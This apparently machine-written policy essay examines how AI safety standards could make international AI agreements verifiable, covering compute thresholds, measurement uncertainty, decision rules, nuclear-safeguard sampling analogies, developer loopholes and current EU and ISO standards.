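# How technical safety standards could support the monitoring and verification of international AI agreements

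## Standards, verification and the argument that links them

A technical safety standard is a written, agreed set of requirements that a system, test or organisation must meet to count as acceptably safe. Engineers follow such standards when they build medical equipment, industrial robots and nuclear plant control systems. Since the late 2010s, standards bodies, which draft these documents by a set procedure, have also been writing standards for artificial intelligence, which companies mostly follow by choice. Some AI governance researchers think these standards could also help verify international agreements, because if governments ever agree to limit dangerous AI, their inspectors will need a precise definition of compliance, and a safety standard might provide one.

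### An inspector with nothing to check against

Suppose two rival states agree that neither will allow the release of a large AI model until somebody has "safety tested" it. A year later, an inspector from one state visits a developer in the other. The developer's staff show the inspector records of a test in which their new model refused to answer nearly all of several thousand questions about explosives and pathogens. If the agreement doesn't define "safety tested", the inspector has no agreed way to decide whether the developer has complied.

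The inspector can't tell whether the developer complied. The agreement doesn't say how big a model must be to count as large. It names no hazards, so the developer chose which ones to test for and left out, for example, the model's ability to break into computer networks. The agreement also doesn't say whether to test the finished product or the version that existed before the developer trained it to refuse requests, whether testers may spend a week trying to trick it, or what score counts as a failure. The inspector can report only that tests took place. One government takes the report as evidence of cheating and the other takes it as evidence of good faith, and the agreement supports either reading.

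Nuclear diplomacy began in roughly this position. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the first resolution of the UN General Assembly, in January 1946, proposed inspections as a safeguard against the misuse of atomic energy but did not define their scope or intrusiveness. The commission created by the resolution debated where inspectors could go and what they could measure until 1949, when the Soviet Union became the second nuclear power and the commission stopped functioning. Better drafting would hardly have saved it, given relations between Washington and Moscow, but even two willing governments would have had no instructions to give an inspector. A panel of government experts convened by the United Nations (2007) later wrote that detecting cheating depends partly on how precisely states' obligations are worded.

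### The terms, told apart on that case

The two states lack a standard. A standard written for their agreement would set a compute threshold (an amount of computation used in training, above which the rule applies), list the hazards, lay down the test procedure and how much effort testers must put into tricking the model, specify the records to keep, and define the result that counts as a failure. *Standards for AI Governance* (Cihon, 2019) borrows a definition from two political scientists, who describe a standard as "a guide for behavior and for judging behavior". Industry mostly cares about guiding behavior, but a treaty needs a standard for judging it.

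*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) describes a consensus that standards matter for the safety of the most capable models, but much less clarity about what people mean by the term. A product standard covers the model itself and how it behaves under test. A process standard covers how an organisation works, such as who signs off a release and what staff do when a test goes badly. A developer might meet one kind of standard and fail the other.

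Conformity assessment means checking something against a standard. Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), defines it as the demonstration that a product, process, system, person or body fulfils specified requirements. It includes testing, inspection and certification. BSI, the British standards body, notes that a first, second or third party may do the work. A developer that assesses its own model is the first party, a ministry that tests the model before buying it is the second, and an independent laboratory is the third. In accreditation, a recognised body vouches that the laboratory is competent and impartial.

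Monitoring is the continuing collection of information about an activity, whether or not any rule applies to it. A meter on the power supply of the developer's data centre would show that tens of thousands of chips are running day and night, but not whether anyone has tested the model.

Inspection is narrower and more intrusive. People or instruments with a right of access examine a site, a system or its records, as when the inspector opens the folder and reruns a sample of the tests. The inspector usually starts from a declaration, a formal statement in which the host state lists its large models and the places where developers train them, and compares it with what is there.

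Verification includes all of this and a judgement about compliance. UNIDIR and VERTIC's *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the UN's disarmament research institute and a London research centre, defines it as gathering and analysing information to judge whether the parties to an agreement are complying. The United Nations panel added that the final judgement belongs to the states themselves, even where an international body does the checking. In the example, the government that sent the inspector therefore does the verifying, using the evidence the inspector supplies.

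"Verification" has a much narrower meaning in technical standards than in arms control, and the arms control meaning is the one that matters for a treaty. The International Organization for Standardization added it as a separate defined term when it revised its vocabulary of conformity assessment (ISO, 2020), and BSI lists it as one function among several, alongside testing and inspection. The two kinds of verification can give opposite answers. An independent laboratory may find that a developer's model meets the standard in every respect while the state is in flagrant breach because it has a second data centre that it never declared. Mayhew and colleagues make the same point about nuclear safeguards, where the main worry is whether a state's declaration is complete.

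They also insist that verification never provides certainty. Negotiators look for "sufficient confidence", which depends on the stakes, the history between the parties and the nature of the promise. In their account, this is a political standard that engineers cannot set. Even with a perfect specification for safety testing, the two governments would still have to decide how many models to sample and how much doubt to accept.

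Enforcement is the response to a finding of non-compliance. The UNIDIR and VERTIC handbook reserves the word for coercion under the authority of the UN Security Council. More commonly, it covers any consequence, from a demand for explanations to trade sanctions or the other side abandoning its own restraint. According to the United Nations panel, verification deters cheating only where the consequences are clear and assured. A standard can establish that the developer failed to comply, but someone still has to decide on the consequences and impose them.

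### How a voluntary standard becomes binding

A standards body cannot compel anyone to follow its standards. They gain force when someone with authority adopts them, which can happen in several ways.

The simplest way to make a standard binding is to cite it in law. A legislature or regulator writes a rule that points to an existing document, which lawyers call incorporation by reference, and breaching the document then breaks the law. O'Keefe, Leung and Anderljung, in a 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, stress that this is common. In the United States, privately developed standards are a main source of mandatory safety measures and the preferred source under federal law, though agencies can still write their own.

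In the European Union, by contrast, legislators first pass general requirements, and the European Commission then asks the European standards bodies (CEN, CENELEC and ETSI) to work out the detail. A company that follows the resulting standard receives a presumption of conformity, meaning that the authorities assume it meets the legal requirement unless someone shows otherwise. The company may use another method, but it must then show that the method meets the requirement, so most will follow the standard. The EU's AI Act uses this approach for high-risk systems. *Harmonising AI* (2021) found that the draft Act's reliance on technical standards had provoked little academic debate.

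Purchasers can enforce standards without legislation. Cihon reports that the US Department of Defense cites international standards in its requests for software proposals, includes them in the contracts and judges the contractor by them.

The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade obliges members to base their regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist, but it doesn't oblige them to regulate. It therefore does more to stop countries from adopting divergent rules than to make lax countries stricter. The agreement covers products and the processes tied to them, which Cihon reads as excluding fundamental AI research. It also lets governments deviate for urgent reasons of safety or national security, and those reasons would come up with advanced AI. Members rarely litigate over the agreement, and Cihon cites a 2015 count of about 25,000 notified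 national measures and six disputes.

States can also use the treaty itself to make a standard binding, either by writing technical rules into an annex or by referring to an existing standard. Cihon's example is the International Maritime Organization's Safety of Life at Sea treaty, which refers to ISO product standards. This route matters most for an agreement between rivals, because only a treaty makes following the standard an obligation that one state owes another. Citation, presumption and procurement create obligations that companies owe to governments, and a government that wants to cheat can stop applying its own law.

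### Where the idea came from

Cihon wrote his 2019 report as a research affiliate of the Center for the Governance of AI, then part of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He worried that countries competing for an AI industry have a reason to regulate it lightly, and that if enough of them do so, oversight will weaken everywhere. He allowed that a new specialised agency might be the right answer, but he left its design aside and asked what existing institutions could do.

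Cihon's evidence suggests that international standards can spread widely. By 2017, ISO's information security standard had nearly 40,000 certifications in 159 countries. Its environmental management standard had more than 360,000 in 171 countries, even though certification can cost more than $100,000 per facility. Cihon acknowledged that the larger environmental problems remained despite this adoption.

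Cihon also explained why some standards spread by themselves and others don't. Everybody gains from using the same Wi-Fi protocol, so nobody needs to enforce it. But a firm that follows a pollution standard bears the cost while its neighbours get the benefit, so each firm is tempted to leave compliance to the others. Standards of this second kind need an institution that checks compliance and rewards or punishes firms. Safety standards for AI research have the same problem. Cihon expected that a safety standard for basic research and development, which is far from any customer, would not appear without deliberate effort.

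Cihon sketched two standards that might be worth the effort. One would begin as a checklist that researchers complete before a project, recording what the system is meant to do, how they have made it robust and how they will monitor it. Later versions could sort projects by risk, add third-party certification, and then connect certification to a monitoring regime for the riskiest projects, such as real-time tracking of researchers' use of large amounts of computing hardware. The other would set a uniform way to measure what AI systems can do. Cihon thought such measurements could make future agreements on AI easier, much as ISO's methods for counting greenhouse gas emissions support the Paris climate agreement. He also thought that a specialised agency, if states ever founded one, could take over standards already in use. These proposals contain most of the later argument in outline. In a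 shorter piece that July in *AI & Global Governance*, Cihon (2019) called standards a first step towards guardrails in the international competition over AI.

Three years later O'Keefe and colleagues put the case in terms of regulation. Their plan for very powerful AI had two parts: find the technical measures that make catastrophic failure less likely, then make sure that the developers at the frontier adopt them. Standards are the usual bridge between the two. In the United States, they wrote, the path from good practice to law often has four steps:

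1. Safety experts in industry, in loose and informal networks, converge on practices that work.
2. Private standards bodies turn some of these into standards by a consensus procedure, with open participation and a right of appeal.
3. If the government passes a law for which one of the standards is suitable, the law incorporates it.
4. International bodies such as ISO try to harmonise the standards of different countries, so that a text that began in one country can have effects abroad.

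They presented this as a description of how regulation happens, without claiming that it is the best way. Their list of drawbacks is long: industry employees fill the committees, the procedure is slow, the public has little say, and a single standard can cost hundreds of dollars to read. Against that, a standard takes loose and varied practices and restates them precisely enough for a newcomer to adopt or a court to apply, and a committee can revise it faster than a parliament can revise a statute. Their practical conclusion was that people worried about AI safety should build the drafting capacity early, because standards bodies take years to do anything. (Cihon, replying to the post, agreed with most of it but warned that standards rarely move the leaders of a field.)

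The fourth step harmonises texts but includes no inspections. In the discussion below the post, one reader suggested that shared standards could help bring about stronger international agreements and become a basis for monitoring AI development across borders. The reader mentioned this only in passing, among other reasons to welcome the proposal, but it contains the claim at issue, that inspectors could use documents written for companies and regulators.

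Meanwhile, other researchers started from verification. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, surveyed ways for one country to gain confidence that another is following agreed rules, and found that physical access to data centres can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), the strategic motive is that a country is more likely to accept caution at home if it can see that its adversaries are being cautious too. Both papers take the rules as given and examine how to detect violations.

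*Verification of Frontier AI*, a 2025 brief by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, is the fullest official treatment of AI verification. The board, a group of independent scientists who advise the United Nations, defines it as the ability to attest to claims about how a developer builds and uses a system without exposing the system or its owner's secrets. The board lists four means of verification: audits by people, software that keeps hard-to-falsify records, hardware that attests to its own use, and legal protection for whistleblowers.

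Some aspects of AI development are easier to verify than others. Current techniques for understanding a model's inner workings are too weak to prove anything about them to an outsider, and many properties are hard even for the developer to establish. The board thought it possible, now or soon, to verify how much computing power a developer uses and where, where its training data came from, and whether it has followed its declared procedures for safety tests. It considered computing power the most promising because frontier models require it, the machines are large and easy to find, and a handful of companies control the supply. Under one scheme the board describes, developers would notify their government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and data centre owners would confirm the notice before switching on the machines. The board judged this technically feasible.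 Experts disagreed about mechanisms inside the chips, with estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to develop them to complete impossibility.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board listed a common basis for developing standards and risk thresholds among the benefits of a verification system. Cihon and O'Keefe and colleagues follow the usual order, in which the standard is written first and the means of checking it are found later. The board thought the means of checking might come first and shape the standard. The two could also develop together gradually. But a standard drafted without considering what an outsider can observe could be useless to an inspector, even if it is good engineering.

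### The argument in five premises

Put together, the claim that today's safety standards could support tomorrow's international inspections rests on five premises.

1. Nobody can verify compliance without a precise statement of what compliance is.
2. Safety standards can supply that statement for AI.
3. Outsiders can check whether a developer meets the standard without learning secrets they should not have.
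4. Writing standards before anyone has the power to enforce them makes a later regime likelier, or better.
5. States can build an international body with access, staff and authority on those standards.

These claims are separate, though they are easy to confuse. Someone can accept the first and reject the second by arguing that two governments could write a number into a treaty, such as a ceiling on the computation used in training, without consulting a standards body. The third concerns both the developer's commercial secrets and the state's military secrets, and a method that protects the commercial ones may not protect the military ones.

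The fourth premise is that work on standards should start before the politics are settled. A reader who accepts the earlier premises might still prefer to wait and leave the drafting to the treaty's own experts, who would at least know what powers their inspectors had. If this premise fails, standards remain useful to a treaty, but there is no special reason to hurry. The fifth premise is that an inspectorate could take its working definitions from standards that companies already use. The inspectorate would be the staff, laboratories and procedures with which an international AI organisation, several of which have been proposed, would carry out verification.

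The sections that follow test the premises in turn, beginning with what a standard has to contain before anyone can check it.

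## What makes a safety standard checkable

The first premise is that nobody can verify compliance without a precise statement of what compliance means. Such a statement is hard to write. For example, two rival governments might plausibly accept a rule that no training run may exceed 10^26 operations without a declared outside test. A training run is the long computation that produces a model, an operation is a single addition or multiplication, and an outside test is an examination by a laboratory that the developer doesn't control. An inspector who tried to apply this rule would soon get stuck, even though its number makes it look far more precise than "large models must be safety tested".

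### The parts of a requirement

ISO's *Conformity assessment* (2025), a guide to drafting standards that someone will later check, separates requirements from test methods and from the rules for assessors. Splitting these further, into ten parts, helps an inspector. The table shows how drafters might fill in each part of the 10^26 rule, and what the inspector loses if they leave it out.

| Part | One way to fill it in | What the inspector loses without it |
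| --- | --- | --- |
| Goal | Keep very capable models out of use until somebody independent has examined them | A way to settle cases that the drafters didn't foresee |
| Scope | Every run by a company or state body under a party's control, including runs on rented machines abroad | An answer to a host who says that military laboratories don't count |
| Trigger | The developer starts a run that it expects to pass the threshold | The date on which the duty began |
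| Obligation | Declare the run, then let an approved laboratory test the model before release | Anything to look for once a large run has turned up |
| Quantity measured | All operations that contribute to the model's abilities | Assurance that both sides are counting the same thing |
| Method of measurement | One stated formula, plus a comparison with chip records | Protection against a developer who picks whichever method gives the lowest answer |
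| Threshold | 10^26 operations | The line itself, since "large" could mean anything |
| Margin of error | 15% either way, at 95% confidence | The ability to tell a violation from a poor measurement |
| Evidence | Training logs, chip records and the laboratory's report, which the developer must keep for five years | Any means of checking a run that has ended |
| Decision rule | Treat a run as above the threshold unless the whole range of error lies below it | A verdict when the range straddles the line |

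The rule's obligation is harder to specify than its trigger, which rests on arithmetic. "An outside test" is nearly as vague as "safety tested" and needs to be defined in just as much detail.

### Counting the operations

Suppose a developer declares that its new model has a trillion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and was trained on 15 trillion tokens (word fragments). A common approximation of the number of operations used in training is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. For each token, the computer performs roughly two operations per parameter to make a prediction and another four to work out how to correct the parameters. By this estimate, the run took 6 × 10^12 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^25 operations, which is a tenth below the threshold, so the developer doesn't have to test the model.

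The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which help developers determine whether certain duties in the EU's AI Act apply to them, include the same formula and show how many choices it leaves open. The formula suits dense models, which use every parameter on every token, but many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters on each token. If the model in this example used a tenth of its parameters at a time, the true figure would be closer to 9 × 10^24, well below the threshold.

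Which computation counts toward the total matters just as much. The European Commission counts the computation that developers spend on generating private synthetic training data, including the output they discard. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the computation for all 100. Suppose that half a trillion of the 15 trillion tokens are synthetic, that an earlier model of the same size wrote them, and that the developer kept one token in ten. The earlier model then wrote 5 trillion tokens at about 2 × 10^12 operations each, which adds 10^25 operations and brings the total to 10^26. This leaves the developer no headroom, although the synthetic text is only a thirtieth of the training data. If the same text had been publicly available, the Commission would not have counted the computation used to produce it, because it may be impossible to distinguish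 from other public text.

The Commission's other method estimates computation from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed, and the share of that speed they achieved. With the values that the Commission uses for Nvidia's H100 chip, a run of 9 × 10^25 operations would occupy 25,000 chips for about twelve weeks. An inspector can check the number of chips and how long they ran, but the achieved share is harder to verify. The Commission's worked example assumes 50%. If the share were actually 56%, the same number of chips running for the same time would exceed the threshold.

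The Commission lets developers choose their estimation method, provided that they document their assumptions and that the estimate is, in their best judgement, accurate to within 30%. A regulator dealing with companies in its own market may be able to accept this. Under a treaty, the party under suspicion would choose the method, and a 30% margin around 9 × 10^25 would run from 6.3 × 10^25 to 1.17 × 10^26. Inspectors without access to the site would probably produce less accurate estimates. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests estimating computation from a data centre's power consumption, but warns that such coarse measurements may catch only large violations.

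### Deciding a case near the line

Suppose the treaty does better than the Commission and gives inspectors enough access to estimate the run's compute to within 15%. The true figure then lies between 7.7 × 10^25 and 1.04 × 10^26, and the top of that range is over the threshold. Even though the inspector is measuring the right quantity with a good instrument, they still can't tell whether the developer was required to run a test.

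JCGM (2012), a guide by a joint committee of international measurement organisations, includes a diagram in which the range around a measurement crosses a limit, labelled "conformity cannot be decided". Knowing how the errors are distributed helps somewhat. If the 15% is a 95% range and the errors follow a bell curve, there is about a 93% chance that the run stayed below the threshold. If the 15% is one standard deviation, the chance is only about 77%, so the drafters should specify which they mean. Reaching a verdict also requires a decision rule, set beforehand, that states how high the chance must be for the run to count as below the threshold.

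The JCGM guide describes several such rules:

- **Simple acceptance** takes the measurement at face value. The run measured 9 × 10^25, so the developer owes no test. The two sides share the risk of a mistake, which can reach 50% when a measurement falls right on the line.
- **Guarded acceptance** moves the limit inwards by the margin of error. A developer escapes the test only if the measurement is below about 8.7 × 10^25, so this developer owes one.
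- **Guarded rejection** moves the limit outwards. The inspector reports a violation only above about 1.18 × 10^26. Traffic police work this way. In the guide's example, officers with a radar whose standard uncertainty is 2% issue tickets at 107 km/h where the limit is 100, and can then be 99.9% sure that the driver was speeding.

The same measurement of a run therefore produces opposite answers, depending on a rule that many drafters would consider a technicality. A treaty should probably use guarded acceptance to decide who must arrange a test and guarded rejection to decide whom to accuse. Cautious developers would then test anything close to the threshold, and nobody would start a diplomatic crisis over a difference within the measurement's margin of error.

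That leaves untested runs between 8.7 × 10^25 and 1.18 × 10^26, where the developer has broken the testing rule but the inspector can't show that the run exceeded 10^26. *Statistical methods*, an ISO standard on judging conformity, provides for a second stage of assessment to reduce the risk of a wrong decision. For a compute rule, the second stage could be full access to the chip records, which the host state might allow occasionally, even if not routinely.

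### How nuclear inspectors decide how much to check

A decision rule settles the result of a single measured run. Inspectors also need to know how often to visit and how much to examine, and nuclear safeguards have a worked-out answer. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states are not turning civilian nuclear material into weapons. It bases its inspections on a unit called the significant quantity, which is roughly the amount of material that might be enough to make a bomb, allowing for manufacturing losses. For plutonium, this is 8 kg. For uranium, it is measured by the content of uranium-235, the isotope that matters for weapons, and is 25 kg of that isotope in highly enriched uranium and 75 kg in less enriched uranium.

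The IAEA also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into the metal parts of a weapon. Plutonium metal would take 7 to 10 days, pure plutonium compounds one to three weeks, plutonium in spent fuel one to three months, and low-enriched uranium three months to a year. These estimates help set the agency's basic goals for detecting a sudden diversion, which its 2001 glossary lists as one month for separated plutonium and fresh highly enriched uranium, three months for the same materials in spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium. A plutonium store therefore needs a check roughly every month and a stock of low-enriched uranium about once a year. Even the monthly check is a compromise, because a state could turn plutonium metal into weapon parts some weeks sooner. The agency now tailors its inspections to each state, with fewer checks at some sites where it has found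 no sign of undeclared activity.

The last ingredient is the detection probability, the chance of catching a diversion that has happened. The IAEA commonly works with three levels: 20%, 50% and 90%. It puts everything together in one formula for the number of items to check:

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D)), rounded up

Here N is the number of items in the store, β is the chance the agency will accept of missing a diversion, and D is the number of items a state would have to empty to obtain one significant quantity. Take a store of 100 containers that each hold 2 kg of plutonium. A significant quantity of plutonium is 8 kg, so a state would need to empty four containers, and D is 4. For a 90% chance of detecting the diversion, inspectors must measure 44 containers. For a 50% chance they need to measure 16, and for a 20% chance only six.

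The definition of the significant quantity determines how many inspectors the agency has to employ, and it is disputed. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* includes a criticism from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, that the values for plutonium and highly enriched uranium are indefensible and should be about eight times smaller. With a significant quantity of 1 kg, a state could get what it needed from a single container, and inspectors would have to measure 90 of the 100 containers for the same confidence. If the critics are right, the agency has been looking for the wrong amount, but it was a definite amount that every party knew in advance, and the critics can state how far off they think it is.

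The threshold of 10^26 operations can serve the same administrative purpose as the 8 kg threshold for plutonium, but it is a less reliable indicator of real danger. The plutonium figure comes from estimates of how much a bomb requires. No comparable physics links a number of operations to a particular harm, and better training methods keep reducing the number needed to reach a given capability.

### Sampling the developer's records

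The same reasoning applies to a developer's records. If a fraction f of the records is false and an inspector checks n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − f)^n. If one record in a hundred is false, the inspector needs about 230 checks for a 90% chance of finding a false record, 69 for a 50% chance, and 23 for a 20% chance.

The number of records inspectors need to check hardly depends on the size of the archive. The IAEA's formula gives 228 checks for 10,000 records, of which 100 are false, and about 230 for ten million records with the same share of false ones. This helps developers protect their secrets, because inspectors can learn a lot from a small part of the files, as long as the inspectors choose which part.

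The fraction f depends on what the developer is trying to hide. To pass off a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations as one of 9 × 10^25, a developer has to conceal a quarter of the computation. If it does so by falsifying a quarter of the chip records, about eight checks will expose it with 90% confidence. Inspectors can use the threshold to determine how large a falsification to look for, much as they use the significant quantity for plutonium.

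Random sampling is a poor way to check test results, because a single altered answer can hide a serious danger. If a developer records 10,000 answers from its model and alters the one that gave working instructions for growing a pathogen, an inspector who checks 230 answers at random has a 2.3% chance of picking that one. Inspectors would do better to rerun the most dangerous questions themselves.

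All these figures also assume that an inspector who picks up a false record will recognise it. The IAEA treats the chance of recognising it as a separate probability, since weighing a container reveals more than counting it. If the inspector recognises only half of the forged logs, the 230 checks become 460. One remedy is to compare the records with something harder to forge. Wasil and colleagues propose that inspections of developers combine audits of documents and training transcripts with staff interviews and perhaps code reviews. A forger would have to keep all of these consistent.

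### False alarms and missed violations

An inspectorate can err by accusing a state that complied or by clearing one that didn't. With a given instrument, it can make one error less often only by making the other more often.

Under the 10^26 rule, reducing false accusations can mean missing many more violations. Assume again that inspectors measure to within 15% at 95% confidence. One developer trains an untested model with 9 × 10^25 operations, which is legal, and another trains one with 1.2 × 10^26, which isn't. If inspectors report every untested run that measures above 10^26, they will wrongly accuse the first developer about 7% of the time and miss the second about 1% of the time. If they report only runs that measure above 1.18 × 10^26, they will almost never accuse the first developer, but they will miss the second about 40% of the time.

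Factories also have to decide how strict a test should be, though the stakes are lower. In an example from the JCGM guide, a manufacturer makes electrical resistors, 10% of which are out of specification, and screens them with a slightly strict test. Of every 100 resistors, 84 pass, including one bad one, and 16 fail, including seven good ones. The manufacturer can throw away the seven good resistors, but a treaty body can't simply accept that some compliant governments will fail.

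Nuclear inspectors therefore keep false alarms rare. In 2001 the IAEA usually set the probability of a false alarm at 5% or less for its accounting tests, and its current glossary gives 1% as an example. Over 200 tests of honest operators, 5% would produce about ten false alarms and 1% about two. Each one requires an investigation, and governments will stop listening to an inspectorate that raises too many. But missed violations do more harm when the stakes are higher, and a single untested model might be the dangerous one. How to weigh false alarms against missed violations is a political question, as is what counts as the "sufficient confidence" that Mayhew and colleagues describe.

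Better measurement would let inspectors avoid this tradeoff. If they could measure the runs to within 5% instead of 15%, they could report violations above about 1.05 × 10^26 and make almost no mistakes about either developer. Work on logging and measuring computation may therefore help a future treaty more than debate about the exact threshold.

### Which kinds of standard suit an inspector

The 10^26 rule is a trigger-and-obligation standard, which means the developer must do a certain thing if a certain condition holds. Some other kinds of standard give an inspector much less to check.

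A design standard prescribes how to build something. A treaty could require that data centres use only chips that log their own activity, or that the machines holding a finished model have no connection to the internet. Inspectors can check such rules by examining the equipment, and they rarely need a margin of error. But design rules lock in the technology of the year they were written, and a developer can comply with every one and still build something dangerous.

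Performance standards set a required result and let the developer choose how to achieve it. For example, a standard might require a model to refuse 99% of a set of requests for help with biological weapons. An inspector can rerun the test and compare scores, which works well only if the test measures the right thing. The inspector also needs access to the model as well as the files.

Under process standards, such as ISO's management-system standards, inspectors can confirm that a named official signed the release form and that the risk committee met in March. They need ordinary audit skills but no access to the model. However, these checks show only that the developer followed its procedure, which a careless organisation can also do.

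A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer writes it, and an assessor judges whether it is convincing. A safety case can cover hazards for which nobody has a test yet, and it puts the burden of proof on the developer, who knows the system best. But between rival states, relying on an assessor's judgment is close to having no rule at all, because each government will bring experts who reach different conclusions. A national regulator can settle such a dispute with a ruling. In a treaty, safety cases are more useful as a source of claims that inspectors can check individually.

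Trigger-and-obligation standards can be easy or nearly impossible to inspect, depending on the trigger. A capability trigger, such as whether a model can design a pathogen, is closer to the real concern than any count of operations. But a developer that doesn't look very hard won't find the capability, and the inspector would have to prove that it was there. Computation is a cruder trigger but a more practical one, because the developer can estimate it before training starts and it leaves traces in chips and electricity bills. For rivals, the most workable combination seems to be a physical trigger and an obligation to run a specific test and keep specific records. The standard can also require safety cases and broad management duties, as long as nobody relies on them for an accusation.

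### Agreements that work by counting

Some arms control agreements had inspectors long before anyone wrote a safety standard for the weapons they covered. Under the INF Treaty, for instance, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a class of missiles without having to decide whether a missile was safe.

Counting is easier than measuring. Under IAEA accounting, a site that holds separate, countable items should show no difference between its records and its stock, and any difference calls for an investigation. A plant that handles powders and liquids will always show some difference because every measurement is slightly off, so the agency has to use statistics before it can say that anything is missing. An agreement about countable objects can do without most of the error margins and decision rules that measurement requires.

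Governments could write AI agreements this way too. They could cap the number of advanced chips at a site, which would not require measuring computation. They could also prohibit training runs above 10^26 operations with no exception for tested models, so the agreement would not have to define a test. Unauthorised data centres are one of the two violations that Wasil and colleagues set out to detect.

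This limits the argument for safety standards. The first premise still holds, because even a ban must define the banned object precisely enough to settle whether a given missile or chip falls under it. But that definition needn't come from a safety standard, and governments that only want to stop or cap something may never need such a standard. They do need one if they want to allow powerful models on condition that the models are safe. Governments seem more likely to want this for AI, because the chips that train a dangerous model also do work that governments want, and counting chips can't distinguish the two uses.

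### Obeying the letter

A precise rule also makes it easier for developers to work out exactly what they can avoid. The European Commission lets developers leave out the computation used to train the parent model in distillation, a technique in which a new model learns from the output of an older one. If the 10^26 rule had the same exclusion, a developer could use 9 × 10^25 operations to train a parent model and another 9 × 10^25 to train the new one. The project would use nearly twice the threshold without any run triggering a test, and the developer would not have to lie.

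A developer could also exploit the margin of error. It could plan a run of 1.15 × 10^26 operations, report 9 × 10^25, and cite the Commission's 30% margin if anybody complained. Nuclear inspectors call the equivalent trick "diversion into MUF" (material unaccounted for). A state removes some material, leaves the records truthful, and hopes that everyone will blame the gap on imprecise scales. The IAEA acknowledges that it has a low chance of detecting this at a large plant with poor measurements.

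The agency's countermeasures would carry over to AI fairly well. It adds up the gaps over several accounting periods, because random errors tend to cancel out and theft doesn't. It also takes its own measurements and compares them with the operator's. If a developer's estimates came out 20% below the inspectors' on run after run, the developer would need to explain the discrepancy, even if each estimate fell within the permitted margin.

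Loopholes like distillation are harder to close because better measurement wouldn't fix them. The Commission addresses them with a general principle, placed above its list, that developers should, as a rule, count all computation that contributes to a model's abilities. The principle states the goal of the requirement, which is useful here even though no inspector can measure it. But the principle also brings back the room for argument that the number was supposed to remove, so it would work better as grounds for demanding an explanation than for making an accusation. The Commission has also said that its list may change with the technology, and it can amend its guidelines on its own authority. Under an international agreement, two rival governments would have to agree on every amendment, quite possibly while one of them was benefiting from the loophole.

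## What today's AI safety standards ask developers to do

The second premise is that safety standards can define precisely what compliance means for AI. As of late 2026, there are many candidates, from an international standard for managing AI to Chinese tests with numerical pass marks. Under most of them, a developer decides how much risk it will accept and then acts on that decision. An inspector could check whether the developer has done so, but the standards themselves rarely set a limit.

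### Standards for managing an organisation

ISO and the IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for AI management systems, in December 2023. These systems are the policies, roles and routines through which an organisation controls its AI work. The standard is not legally binding, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a news report by the law firm Pinsent Masons. To be certified, an organisation must follow the standard's main clauses (Davies, 2024, *ISO standard offers AI Management System template*). Under these clauses, leaders must adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities. Staff must assess risks, study how the systems affect people, run internal audits and fix what the audits find. An annex lists 38 controls, and an organisation may leave some out if it justifies the omission in writing.

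Outside companies certify, for a fee, that an organisation complies with ISO/IEC 42001. But they assess its management system, according to *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* from AIQI, a consortium concerned with AI certification. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, obtained a certificate in January 2025, according to the AI Governance Handbook's *International Standards (ISO/IEC)*. The certificate does not show whether a Claude model could help someone grow a pathogen.

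The European standards for the AI Act deal more directly with products. JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, is writing them at the European Commission's request. They cover high-risk systems, such as software for hiring or policing, so most would apply to a frontier model only after someone builds it into such a product.

EN 18286, on quality management, was the first to appear. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a framework for governance, documentation and control throughout a system's life. It took effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Companies that follow it can claim a presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act's rule on quality management. However, the Act won't take full effect until 2028, partly because the standards were late.

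Three more drafts went to national standards bodies for comment in May 2026. They include CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1*, which covers the logs that AI systems keep, and *prEN 18282*, which covers cybersecurity. The cybersecurity draft is meant to provide objective criteria for deciding whether a protective measure achieves its goal. Inspectors need criteria of this kind.

CEN-CENELEC's draft *AI Risk Management* (2026) requires providers to identify hazards, estimate the probability and severity of each harm, reduce the risks, test the system and document all of this. Providers must also set objective criteria for which risks are acceptable, but the draft "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Two companies that sell similar hiring software could therefore tolerate very different numbers of wrongly rejected applicants, and both might comply if each could justify its criteria.

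A government without a seat on the committee would want to know how the committee chose such requirements, which is hard to find out even within the EU. Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the European Commission in late November for more transparency in the drafting of AI standards, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

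### The EU code for the most capable models

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to what an international agreement would cover. Its *Safety and Security Chapter* (European Commission, 2025) concerns models with "systemic risk". The AI Act presumes that a model has this risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Independent experts appointed by the Commission led the drafting. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest statement yet of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models, and thought it might shape norms elsewhere.

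Signing the code is voluntary, and a signatory may withdraw at any time, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. However, the duties in the Act that the code helps developers meet are binding. They became enforceable on 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026).

A signatory writes a safety framework and gives it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The signatory must examine at least four dangers: loss of human control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It tests the model, reports to the AI Office, and reassesses its framework at least every 12 months, as the law firm Kennedys notes.

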